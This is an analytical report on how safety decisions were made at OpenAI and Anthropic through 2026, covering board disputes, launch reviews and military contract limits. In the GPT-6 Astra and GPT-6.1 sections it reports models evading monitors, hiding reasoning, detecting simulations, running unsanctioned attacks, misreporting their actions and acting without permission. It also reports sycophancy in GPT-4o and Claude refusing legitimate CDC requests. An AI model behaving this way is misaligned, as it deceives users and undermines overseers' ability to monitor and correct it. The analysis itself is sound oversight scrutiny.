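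Sutskever misjudged how employees would react, testifying that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. Within days, executives were telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case, and he came to support Altman's return.

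Microsoft had no vote in the board's decision to remove Altman in November 2023. Altman had told the US Senate that May that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, which accurately described its formal authority. Its real power came from being able to hire OpenAI's staff. On 20 November Microsoft hired Altman to lead a new AI group, and OpenAI's employees could now threaten to resign together without facing unemployment. The directors could keep to their decision, but they might have been left with almost no staff.

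According to Sutskever, on Saturday 18 November the board discussed a proposal to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined one of the calls. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors being much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

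Altman was back by 21 November. Legally, the board had reversed its own decision, since nobody overruled the directors, and most of those who had dismissed him agreed to leave. The episode is the clearest known case of a board at an AI company holding formal authority without real authority. But the decision was unusually disruptive. Employees who would resign over the loss of a chief executive, when a rich partner was offering them all jobs, might accept a board's decision to postpone a model.

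### Was it about trust or about safety?

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which blamed lost trust rather than safety concerns, as Stokel-Walker also notes. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but had been too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

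Outsiders have little to judge the investigation by. OpenAI published a summary of the conclusions, but the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company, relying on a *New Yorker* article from April 2026, alleges that the investigators never wrote a report. It also alleges that the departing directors made the investigation a condition of leaving. If there is no report, nobody can now check which incidents the investigators classed as matters of trust.

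The classification matters because some incidents fit both descriptions. McCauley told the court that the board "did not have a high confidence at all" that it was getting honest information for its decisions. Some of that information concerned safety reviews. Directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about a review cannot oversee safety, even if they consider the model harmless. The investigators' conclusion is therefore compatible with a serious failure of safety oversight, but it rules out the popular theory that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous new system.

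### The Deployment Safety Board

These reviews belonged to the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. OpenAI's own board had no Safety and Security Committee until 2024. Microsoft told the British government in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* that the two companies had set up the joint board's processes in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels at which a model needed review before its first release or before a later deployment in another product. Microsoft said they had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

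Microsoft did not mention that GPT-4 had apparently reached users before that review. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version in India through Bing. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on preparing for advanced AI, described the incident under oath at Musk's trial. She said the model did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents" while the stakes were low. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony and counts the test among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

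Other details of the Indian test come from unsworn accounts. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the *New Yorker* article, whose reporters found that Microsoft went ahead without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Altman did not tell his board about the test.

In June 2024 Microsoft denied to the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that they had included an early version and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers did little to contest Campbell's story, but they got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

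The basic fact is well supported, and it reveals a weakness in the joint board regardless of Altman's honesty. A shared review board can bind a partner only if someone can withhold the model from that partner, and Microsoft already had the model and controlled the product in which it wanted to test it. If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft could ignore the advice.

Two unsworn accounts describe a second incident. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman assured his directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Florida's lawyers similarly say that directors asked for proof and discovered that some features lacked approval.

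### Did the lawyers exempt GPT-4 Turbo?

The best-documented dispute dates from 2023 and concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, as far as she understood, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). According to AI Directory, she then made sure the model went through the review anyway.

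Sutskever's memo contains the same accusation, under a heading about Altman lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, established in Sutskever's deposition that he had heard the story from Murati and had never asked Kwon about it, so his account does not independently support hers. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He also conceded that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review, although he thought at the time that he knew. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

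The remaining sources are Murati, who has first-hand evidence of what Altman told her, and Kwon. Florida's lawyers quote Kwon's reply to a question about the supposed legal advice: "ugh … confused where sam got that impression". They took the quotation from the *New Yorker*, so it is not Kwon's testimony. They also write that Altman spoke to OpenAI's president, who was Brockman, not Murati. Either Altman said it to both of them or the lawyers named the wrong officer in the complaint.

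Kwon's words support Murati on the main point, that the lawyers had not given the advice, but they don't establish that Altman knew this. He could have caused the same confusion by misremembering a conversation with his lawyer. OpenAI's lawyers questioned how much Sutskever knew, and Altman described himself to the court as "an honest and trustworthy business person". Murati described her criticism as "completely management related". She now runs a rival AI company, which gives OpenAI grounds to question her motives, but she had also worked to bring Altman back in 2023.

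The incident is better evidence about authority at OpenAI than about anyone's character. Murati took the claim seriously enough to check it, which suggests that people at OpenAI thought the legal department could decide whether a model needed review. A lawyer with that power could keep a model from going to the safety board without judging it safe. The Safety Advisory Group now makes that decision, but in 2023 the safeguard was a senior executive who doubted what the chief executive had told her and checked. A more junior employee might not have checked, and Murati left in 2024.

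### Who shortened the testing of GPT-4o?

The evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a model it launched in May 2024, is weaker than the evidence from Musk's suit because most of it consists of allegations. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove. Neither the plaintiff's lawyers nor the people they quote have answered questions about it under oath.

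The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They alleged that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, the model their son used. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made the same allegation in almost the same words. Florida's lawyers had read the Raine complaint and cite it elsewhere, so their allegation does not corroborate it.

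Florida's complaint usually gives its sources in footnotes, so a reader can see how well it supports each claim about the launch.

| What Florida alleges | What it cites |
|---|---|
| OpenAI moved the launch forward to the day before Google's | Nothing |
| Staff had one week for an evaluation that needed months | Nothing |
| Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time | Nothing on Altman's part; a press report for an unnamed employee's complaint about the process |
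| The preparedness team later admitted that testing was "squeezed" | Nothing |
| The rushed review led Sutskever and Jan Leike, a head of safety research, to leave | Nothing |
| OpenAI put shipping new products first | Press reports quoting William Saunders, a former safety researcher |

Some of these claims have better support than the footnotes suggest. In July 2024 the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed insiders, reported that staff had squeezed the tests into a single week to meet a launch date. The newspaper said OpenAI's leaders in general had set the date. The claim that Altman himself refused the extra time seems to have entered the public record through the lawsuits.

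Florida's lawyers had a legal reason to blame Altman for the schedule. They want to hold him personally liable, and they argue that a Florida court has authority over him because he "personally participated" in the conduct. Blaming an unnamed product manager instead would have given the state no case against him. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* singles out his inclusion as a defendant. The lawyers also state near the beginning of the complaint that, apart from the defendants' public statements, they plead everything "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not claim to know it directly.

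One of their claims, which links Sutskever's and Leike's departures from OpenAI to the GPT-4o launch, conflicts with sworn testimony. When asked in his deposition why he had left, Sutskever did not mention GPT-4o and said he had "a big new vision" that seemed to suit a new company better. He may have been tactful because of his financial stake, but this is the only answer he has given under oath. The claim is more plausible for Leike, who wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", although he was describing a trend rather than this launch.

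OpenAI told the *Washington Post* in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In the Raine case, it denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer objected that this did not address the charge that testing was rushed. Neither OpenAI nor the lawyer identified who set the launch date in these statements.

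If Altman did overrule the safety staff, he may not have broken any rule. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress who wrote to Altman about OpenAI's treatment of safety concerns, cite a company statement of 21 May 2024 that the Safety Advisory Group was already making recommendations before deployment. The group's role was advisory then too, so the framework would have allowed him to override it by refusing to wait. Skipping required tests would have breached the framework, but the published evidence points to hurried tests rather than missing ones.

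Another month of the same testing also probably would not have prevented the harms in these lawsuits, because the tests covered catastrophic risks, not what months of intimate conversation might do to a vulnerable teenager. OpenAI also changed the model after launch, including in a 2025 update that made it excessively flattering. The people who decided what to test for and those who approved the later changes may have mattered more than whoever set the launch date.

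### What the states could still find out

Uthmeier said at a news conference that OpenAI and Altman had "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (Fortune, 2026). To prove this, his office would need the warnings themselves, which it can demand through a lawsuit. The most useful documents would be the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on GPT-4o and the messages in which somebody chose the launch date.

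Other states began by investigating, and in June 2026 several sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, about the safety of ChatGPT's users. The company promised to respond "constructively" and said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously, according to Fortune (2026). A subpoena lets officials read internal documents before they decide what to allege, whereas Florida's account of OpenAI's management rests largely on journalism.

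*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The states can win by proving that OpenAI misled the public about its product, without proving who inside the company approved it. If OpenAI settles first, the records of the GPT-4o decision will probably stay private.

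## Launches that were delayed, restricted, cancelled or regretted

The records of GPT-4o's original launch may stay private, but OpenAI has published an account of a bad update to the model eleven months later. The company admits that it released the update despite some testers' doubts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed, restricted or cancelled releases and gave safety as the reason. These cases are a good place to look for an example of a safety team stopping a launch that its chief executive wanted, if that has ever happened.

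### GPT-4o, April 2025: launching despite testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later, explains how the update got through the company's review.

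At the time, OpenAI checked new versions in four ways. Staff ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced model designers talked to the model at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and a failure could block a launch. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

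The automated results were good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some designers worried about its tone and style, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the designers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

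The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added as a reward in training the update. OpenAI was therefore treating approval as evidence of quality after training the model partly to win it. According to the company's early assessment, the added reward and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The designers' impressions were vaguer than the ratings but more independent as evidence.

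OpenAI did not identify who made the decision. The approval process in the Preparedness Framework probably did not apply, because an update to the model's personality had no obvious chance of reaching a threshold for severe harm. The decision therefore need not have gone to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or to Sam Altman, and research or product leads may well have made it. The doubters were model designers with a mild reservation, and nobody had suggested that they could veto the update. The case is good evidence that people at OpenAI could set aside such doubts, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the head of safety had firmly objected.

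OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday staff could see that the model's behavior was a problem, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could affect many people.

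The company then changed its rules for launches. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch, to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, and to act on testers' impressions even when A/B test results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it had expected users to notice little difference.

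These changes gave the testers' impressions more weight but did not give them a veto. Someone still has to judge whether a feeling that the model is "off" is serious enough to stop a launch, and OpenAI did not say who. Its account is more credible than most because the company admits a mistake, but saying that "we" made the wrong call also shields whoever made it from blame.

### Claude Mythos: choosing who gets the model

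Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected companies, including Apple, because the model can find serious flaws in software and could also exploit them, according to MacRumors (2026). The restricted release was part of Project Glasswing, a programme intended to help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, said at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

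Penn explained the June release but may not have decided on it. Under Anthropic's safety framework, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had formal authority to restrict Mythos. The public record does not seem to show which of them proposed the restriction, or whether product staff wanted a wider launch.

Members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) reportedly encouraged the restricted release, which is plausible because one trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank and would have understood the danger. However, the trustees would have had a vote only if Anthropic had justified the release mainly by comparing the model with rivals' models, which it was unlikely to do for a model it considered too capable to sell widely.

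The trustees' encouragement would matter more if Amodei had been planning a general release until they spoke to him, but no evidence of such a plan seems to have become public. It is just as likely that management had already chosen a restricted release and the trustees approved of it. Anyone at Anthropic who passed on the story also had a motive, because the company was preparing to go public and an attentive trust would make its unusual structure look effective. The report is therefore weak evidence that the trustees influenced the decision, and no evidence that they could have imposed it.

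Restricting a model is also easier for a chief executive to accept than cancelling it, because some customers can use it at once, the company learns from them, and a safer version can follow. Anthropic had another reason to be careful because governments were watching. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) notes that Mythos's capabilities prompted regulatory scrutiny even though few companies could use it.

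### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from warning to release

OpenAI reported on GPT-6 Astra several times before releasing it, which makes this the easiest of the cases to date.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused certain training, for two weeks in all, after its models breached Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, and paused internal work on it that fell short of new security controls |
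| 18 August | Announced wider monitoring and kept its largest training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run, which was for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing it, initially to businesses |

The pause in training followed the breach of Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. It does not seem to have depended on any threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The restrictions of 7 August followed an assessment of Astra's cyber skills, for which the framework did have a rule. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already determined Astra was Critical. OpenAI wrote that day only of "preliminary evidence" that the model might be Critical, and confirmed the rating two weeks later.

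According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It told the public the next day. It also told the White House that it would delay the release, and an official described the delay to Axios as voluntary. Because Astra was only possibly Critical at that point, OpenAI arguably applied its rule on halting development sooner than the wording required.

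Earlier that week Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The assessment of Astra may have strengthened a policy that security engineers were already carrying out.

OpenAI's monitoring rules of 18 August gave staff a new role in stopping work. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A training run can therefore be stopped because staff are unsure, while a launch does not have to wait for an undecided SAG. OpenAI did not explain what happens if the research team wants to continue and the safety team does not. The rule also does not change who decides whether to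 release a model.

OpenAI slowed down even though its main competitor did not. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed OpenAI's pause. She argued that pacing development means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, with no fixed length of delay.

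OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The two decisions were consistent, because the run was for later models and OpenAI had by then set new security requirements for it. Restarting the run may have mattered more than releasing Astra, since it committed the company to training a more capable model. OpenAI disclosed the restart in a single sentence and did not name who approved it.

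### Who approved Astra?

In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September and its safety overview at launch, OpenAI used "we" throughout and did not mention SAG, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or Altman. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, describes new alignment tests (tests of whether a model acts as its developers and users intend) that could block even internal use. It also describes alerts to people who could stop a task, but its discussion of internal use identifies those people only by what they do.

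If OpenAI followed its framework, Altman or a designee approved the launch after hearing from SAG, and the SSC did not halt it. The published timetable does not show whether SAG recommended the release without reservation, attached conditions, or advised waiting.

Altman publicly supported the delay. He told the journalist Alex Heath that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", as quoted on the page for Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes him as saying in the same conversation, "I think it is a good time to slow down." On 2 September, the day before the launch, Altman told Axios (2026) that he suspected progress on alignment and safety would determine OpenAI's pace from then on.

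These statements are on the record and consistent, so the delay probably did not go strongly against his wishes. But he made them after the company had slowed down, when a chief executive who had lost an argument would have had good reason to present the outcome as his own policy. He also told Heath that he wanted people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company", and a well-publicised delay would serve that aim.

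Altman and the company also gave different reasons for slowing down. Altman told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably act as intended. The company's posts emphasized cyber capability and security more, and it told Fortune that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. All of these concerns can be genuine, but who has a say depends on which concern is being addressed. Cyber capability has a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so SAG had a defined part in assessing it. For misalignment, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, which left its leaders more freedom to decide when the problem was bad enough to stop work.

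OpenAI limited Astra's launch. It first offered the model to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, and it gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers before a wider group of defenders. OpenAI judged Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting safety restrictions, but admitted that it was harder for staff to monitor. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and in some tests it evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to.

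Someone therefore accepted that one safeguard would get worse in return for improvements in others. The decision is defensible because the evasion occurred largely when testers had asked for it, and a safety team with a veto might have made the same choice. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to state more clearly that finding no failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable in other settings. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI kept the model on sale. Jackson, who describes the findings, adds that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

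### GPT-6.1 Astra: the cancelled October release

Ray reports that OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The *Wall Street Journal* had the fullest account. 杨 (2026) summarises it in Chinese in *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra*, reporting that researchers raised several safety concerns during internal testing and that OpenAI decided to cancel the launch. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, to handle more complex tasks without human help.

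Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had fallen short of the company's internal standard in alignment tests. It sometimes failed to report truthfully what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services despite safety risks. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for each kind of fault.

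So the objectors were researchers, and the head of safety systems explained the decision. Nobody has publicly said who made it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it to the company. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral", apparently because no government had ordered it. Altman or the SSC may have stopped the launch, but the decision might also have been made at a lower level, if Jain's department reported a failed test and nobody asked for an exception.

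The phrase "meet the bar" favours this last possibility, because it suggests that OpenAI had a standard before it saw the results. OpenAI had also told the public in early September that alignment tests could now block the internal use of Astra models. After the GPT-4o update, it had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and seventeen months later it cancelled a model partly for deception. If the promise contributed to the cancellation, the people who wrote the new rule in 2025 and those who later set the passing score had more influence over GPT-6.1 than anyone at the last meeting about it. But OpenAI has not published the passing score, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a fixed test or executives judged it not good enough.

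Earlier in September, Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow the development of its most advanced models, and Altman had agreed, according to 杨. Cancelling an unready model a few weeks later was consistent with that position, and releasing it would have been embarrassing.

The faults were also commercial problems. A customer who leaves an agent to work alone needs to know what it has done and does not want it to exceed its instructions. A head of product who cared only about sales might have hesitated to replace GPT-6 Astra with a model that was worse in both respects. The GPT-4o update was considerably different, because many users enjoyed its fault.

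Jackson thought the cancellation would hurt OpenAI because it came just before the company's annual developer conference and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and could keep using the base model underneath GPT-6.1 for later versions. On the day of the conference, it added material to its system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. By 23 November, according to MacRumors, it was already bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol, from a newer generation of models, to ChatGPT.

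### Did a safety team overrule a chief executive?

| Launch | Who objected | Who decided | Outcome | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Some expert testers, mildly | Not disclosed | Released, then withdrawn within days; launch rules changed | The company's own post-mortem |
| Claude Mythos (2026) | Nobody named; trustees reportedly encouraged restriction | Amodei and the RSO had the formal authority | Selected companies first, then a safer version | Company statements and press reports |
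| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Nobody named | Altman or a designee had the formal authority | Delayed, then released with extra safeguards | Company posts and interviews with Altman |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Researchers | Not disclosed | Cancelled | An interview with the head of safety systems |

None of the four cases shows a safety body stopping a launch that the chief executive still wanted after seeing the evidence. OpenAI planned an October release of GPT-6.1 before it had the test results, and Altman presumably supported the plan at the time. To establish that safety staff prevailed over him, an outsider would need to know that he still wanted the launch after reading the results.

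Most of the evidence that safety staff prevailed comes from GPT-6.1. Researchers raised concerns, the company gave up a scheduled product at an awkward moment, and its head of safety systems spoke for the company afterwards. Companies don't usually send a safety manager to announce a commercial decision. This is good reason to think her department's evidence was decisive, but it doesn't show that anyone opposed her.

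Agreement is the simpler explanation for both Astra cases. Altman had publicly called for slower development, the faults in GPT-6.1 would have annoyed customers, and the framework already had a rule for models as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had other motives too. The government was preparing a voluntary review of new models, and the company was expected to go public and had recently lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

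There seem to be no published accounts from unnamed insiders of a fight over either Astra model. That is slight evidence that OpenAI's staff agreed, because they have talked to reporters before. Within about two months of GPT-4o's launch in 2024, staff complained to the *Washington Post* that its testing had been rushed. But those complaints came from people who thought safety concerns had been overruled. If product staff lost an argument over GPT-6.1, they would have had less reason to talk, because they would have had to admit that they had wanted to release a deceptive model.

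The two Astra decisions therefore reveal little about who would win a real dispute. Take the earlier invented figures: an objection stops a launch 95% of the time if safety staff hold a veto, and 80% of the time if a cautious chief executive decides. If the staff objected in both cases, and the delay of GPT-6 Astra counts as a stopped launch, the chance that they hold a veto rises from 50% to

0.95² / (0.95² + 0.80²) = 0.9025 / 1.5425,

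or about 59%. Even this is generous, because the two decisions came within eight weeks of each other, under the same chief executive and after the same security breach, and so are hardly independent.

Safety staff can have real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, even when the chief executive agrees with them. Altman could not have known from his own experience whether GPT-6.1 misreported its actions, so he would have depended on tests that researchers designed, ran and interpreted. If he accepted their conclusion without investigating it himself, they controlled the outcome even though he could have overruled them.

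That kind of authority lasts only until leaders have other evidence they prefer. In the GPT-4o case, the designers offered an impression, the A/B test provided figures from real users, and OpenAI relied on the figures. By 2026 its safety staff had their own measurements of deception and of acting without permission, and the company had promised to let such problems block a launch. A better test of their authority would be a model that does badly on those measurements when customers want it badly and a rival is about to release something similar.

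## Limits on military use: what the contract disputes of 2026 revealed

On 24 February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government set out to remove Claude from its systems. On the day of the ultimatum, Anthropic also published a policy that ended its commitment to pause, a change its leaders justified by citing competitors. They kept the military limits that same week, although the Pentagon could hurt the company far more directly than competitors could.

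Court filings show who negotiated. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin drew on emails between the two sides and on sworn written declarations. Neither side contested most of the facts she used.

### Which limits Anthropic traded away

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, adopted Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave these customers looser rules than it gave the public. By January 2026 its usage policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but the policy had always forbidden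 lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining rules and kept only two. Someone reading only the usage policy could not have known which of its prohibitions were negotiable.

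Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and he argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds that the company had never tested Claude for either use. Better models would weaken his case against autonomous weapons but probably strengthen his case against surveillance, because they could do more of it.

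Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the limits would have restricted the military little. The two sides still fought over the wording because it determined who would judge difficult cases later. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

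### Who spoke for Anthropic

Amodei did much of the negotiating himself. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, he exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, went with him to meet Hegseth on 24 February and later described the meeting in a declaration. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then threatened one of two penalties that are hard to reconcile: designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoking the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

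On 26 February Anthropic published Amodei's refusal to accept the two uses, though he conceded that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

It is less clear who wrote the limits. Lin quotes a declaration in which the company calls them limits "we have determined are essential", without identifying who "we" were. Her account of the facts mentions neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei would have been reckless not to warn his directors before risking a government-wide ban, so they probably knew. But no published rule required him to get consent from them or from the trustees, whose veto covers only certain Risk Reports.

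Investors applied some pressure. Reuters reported in early March that several were urging Anthropic's executives to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed it with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The encyclopedia article *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute* reports that 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the government acted, and the company told the court that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

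Amodei kept the limits but continued to negotiate. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". The emails are good evidence that Amodei controlled Anthropic's concessions as well as its refusal. He might have accepted softer wording if the talks had continued, but the emails don't establish how much he would have conceded.

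Amodei also settled the one known case in which someone else at Anthropic appeared to question a military use, telling the Pentagon that the company had no objection. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court file said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael attributed the questioning to an unnamed Anthropic executive and took it to mean that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about morality, law or Claude's competence.

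### Who can grant an exception?

Anthropic announced in 2024 that it might tailor its usage restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. It did not say who at the company would make that judgement. The looser military terms of January 2026 came from decisions of this kind. Somebody at Anthropic must have approved offensive cyber operations, but the public record doesn't seem to show who.

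In a declaration, Michael described a more unusual kind of exception. He recalled a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of Anthropic's red lines. This was his basis for charging that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations apart from its usage policy, and she read Michael's account as describing an offer to permit exceptions.

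Both descriptions could fit the same conversation. Anthropic may have meant the call as flexibility, since a ban with exceptions is less strict than one without. To a commander, though, it would have meant waiting for an executive's permission during an emergency. The arrangement would also have given great power to whoever answered the phone, who would have had minutes to decide and perhaps no access to classified facts. An exception agreed in advance takes longer to obtain but is easier for lawyers, security staff and directors to examine.

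### Enforcing a limit from outside a classified network

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values, running software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and making customers agree to the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and it cannot interrupt the model.

The two red lines were therefore promises in a contract, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a contractor, a leak or the Pentagon itself.

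Training can restrict a customer more directly, because the model may refuse a request even if the contract permits it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, which required staff to loosen a technical limit for a legitimate government user. No one seems to have suspected bad faith at the time.

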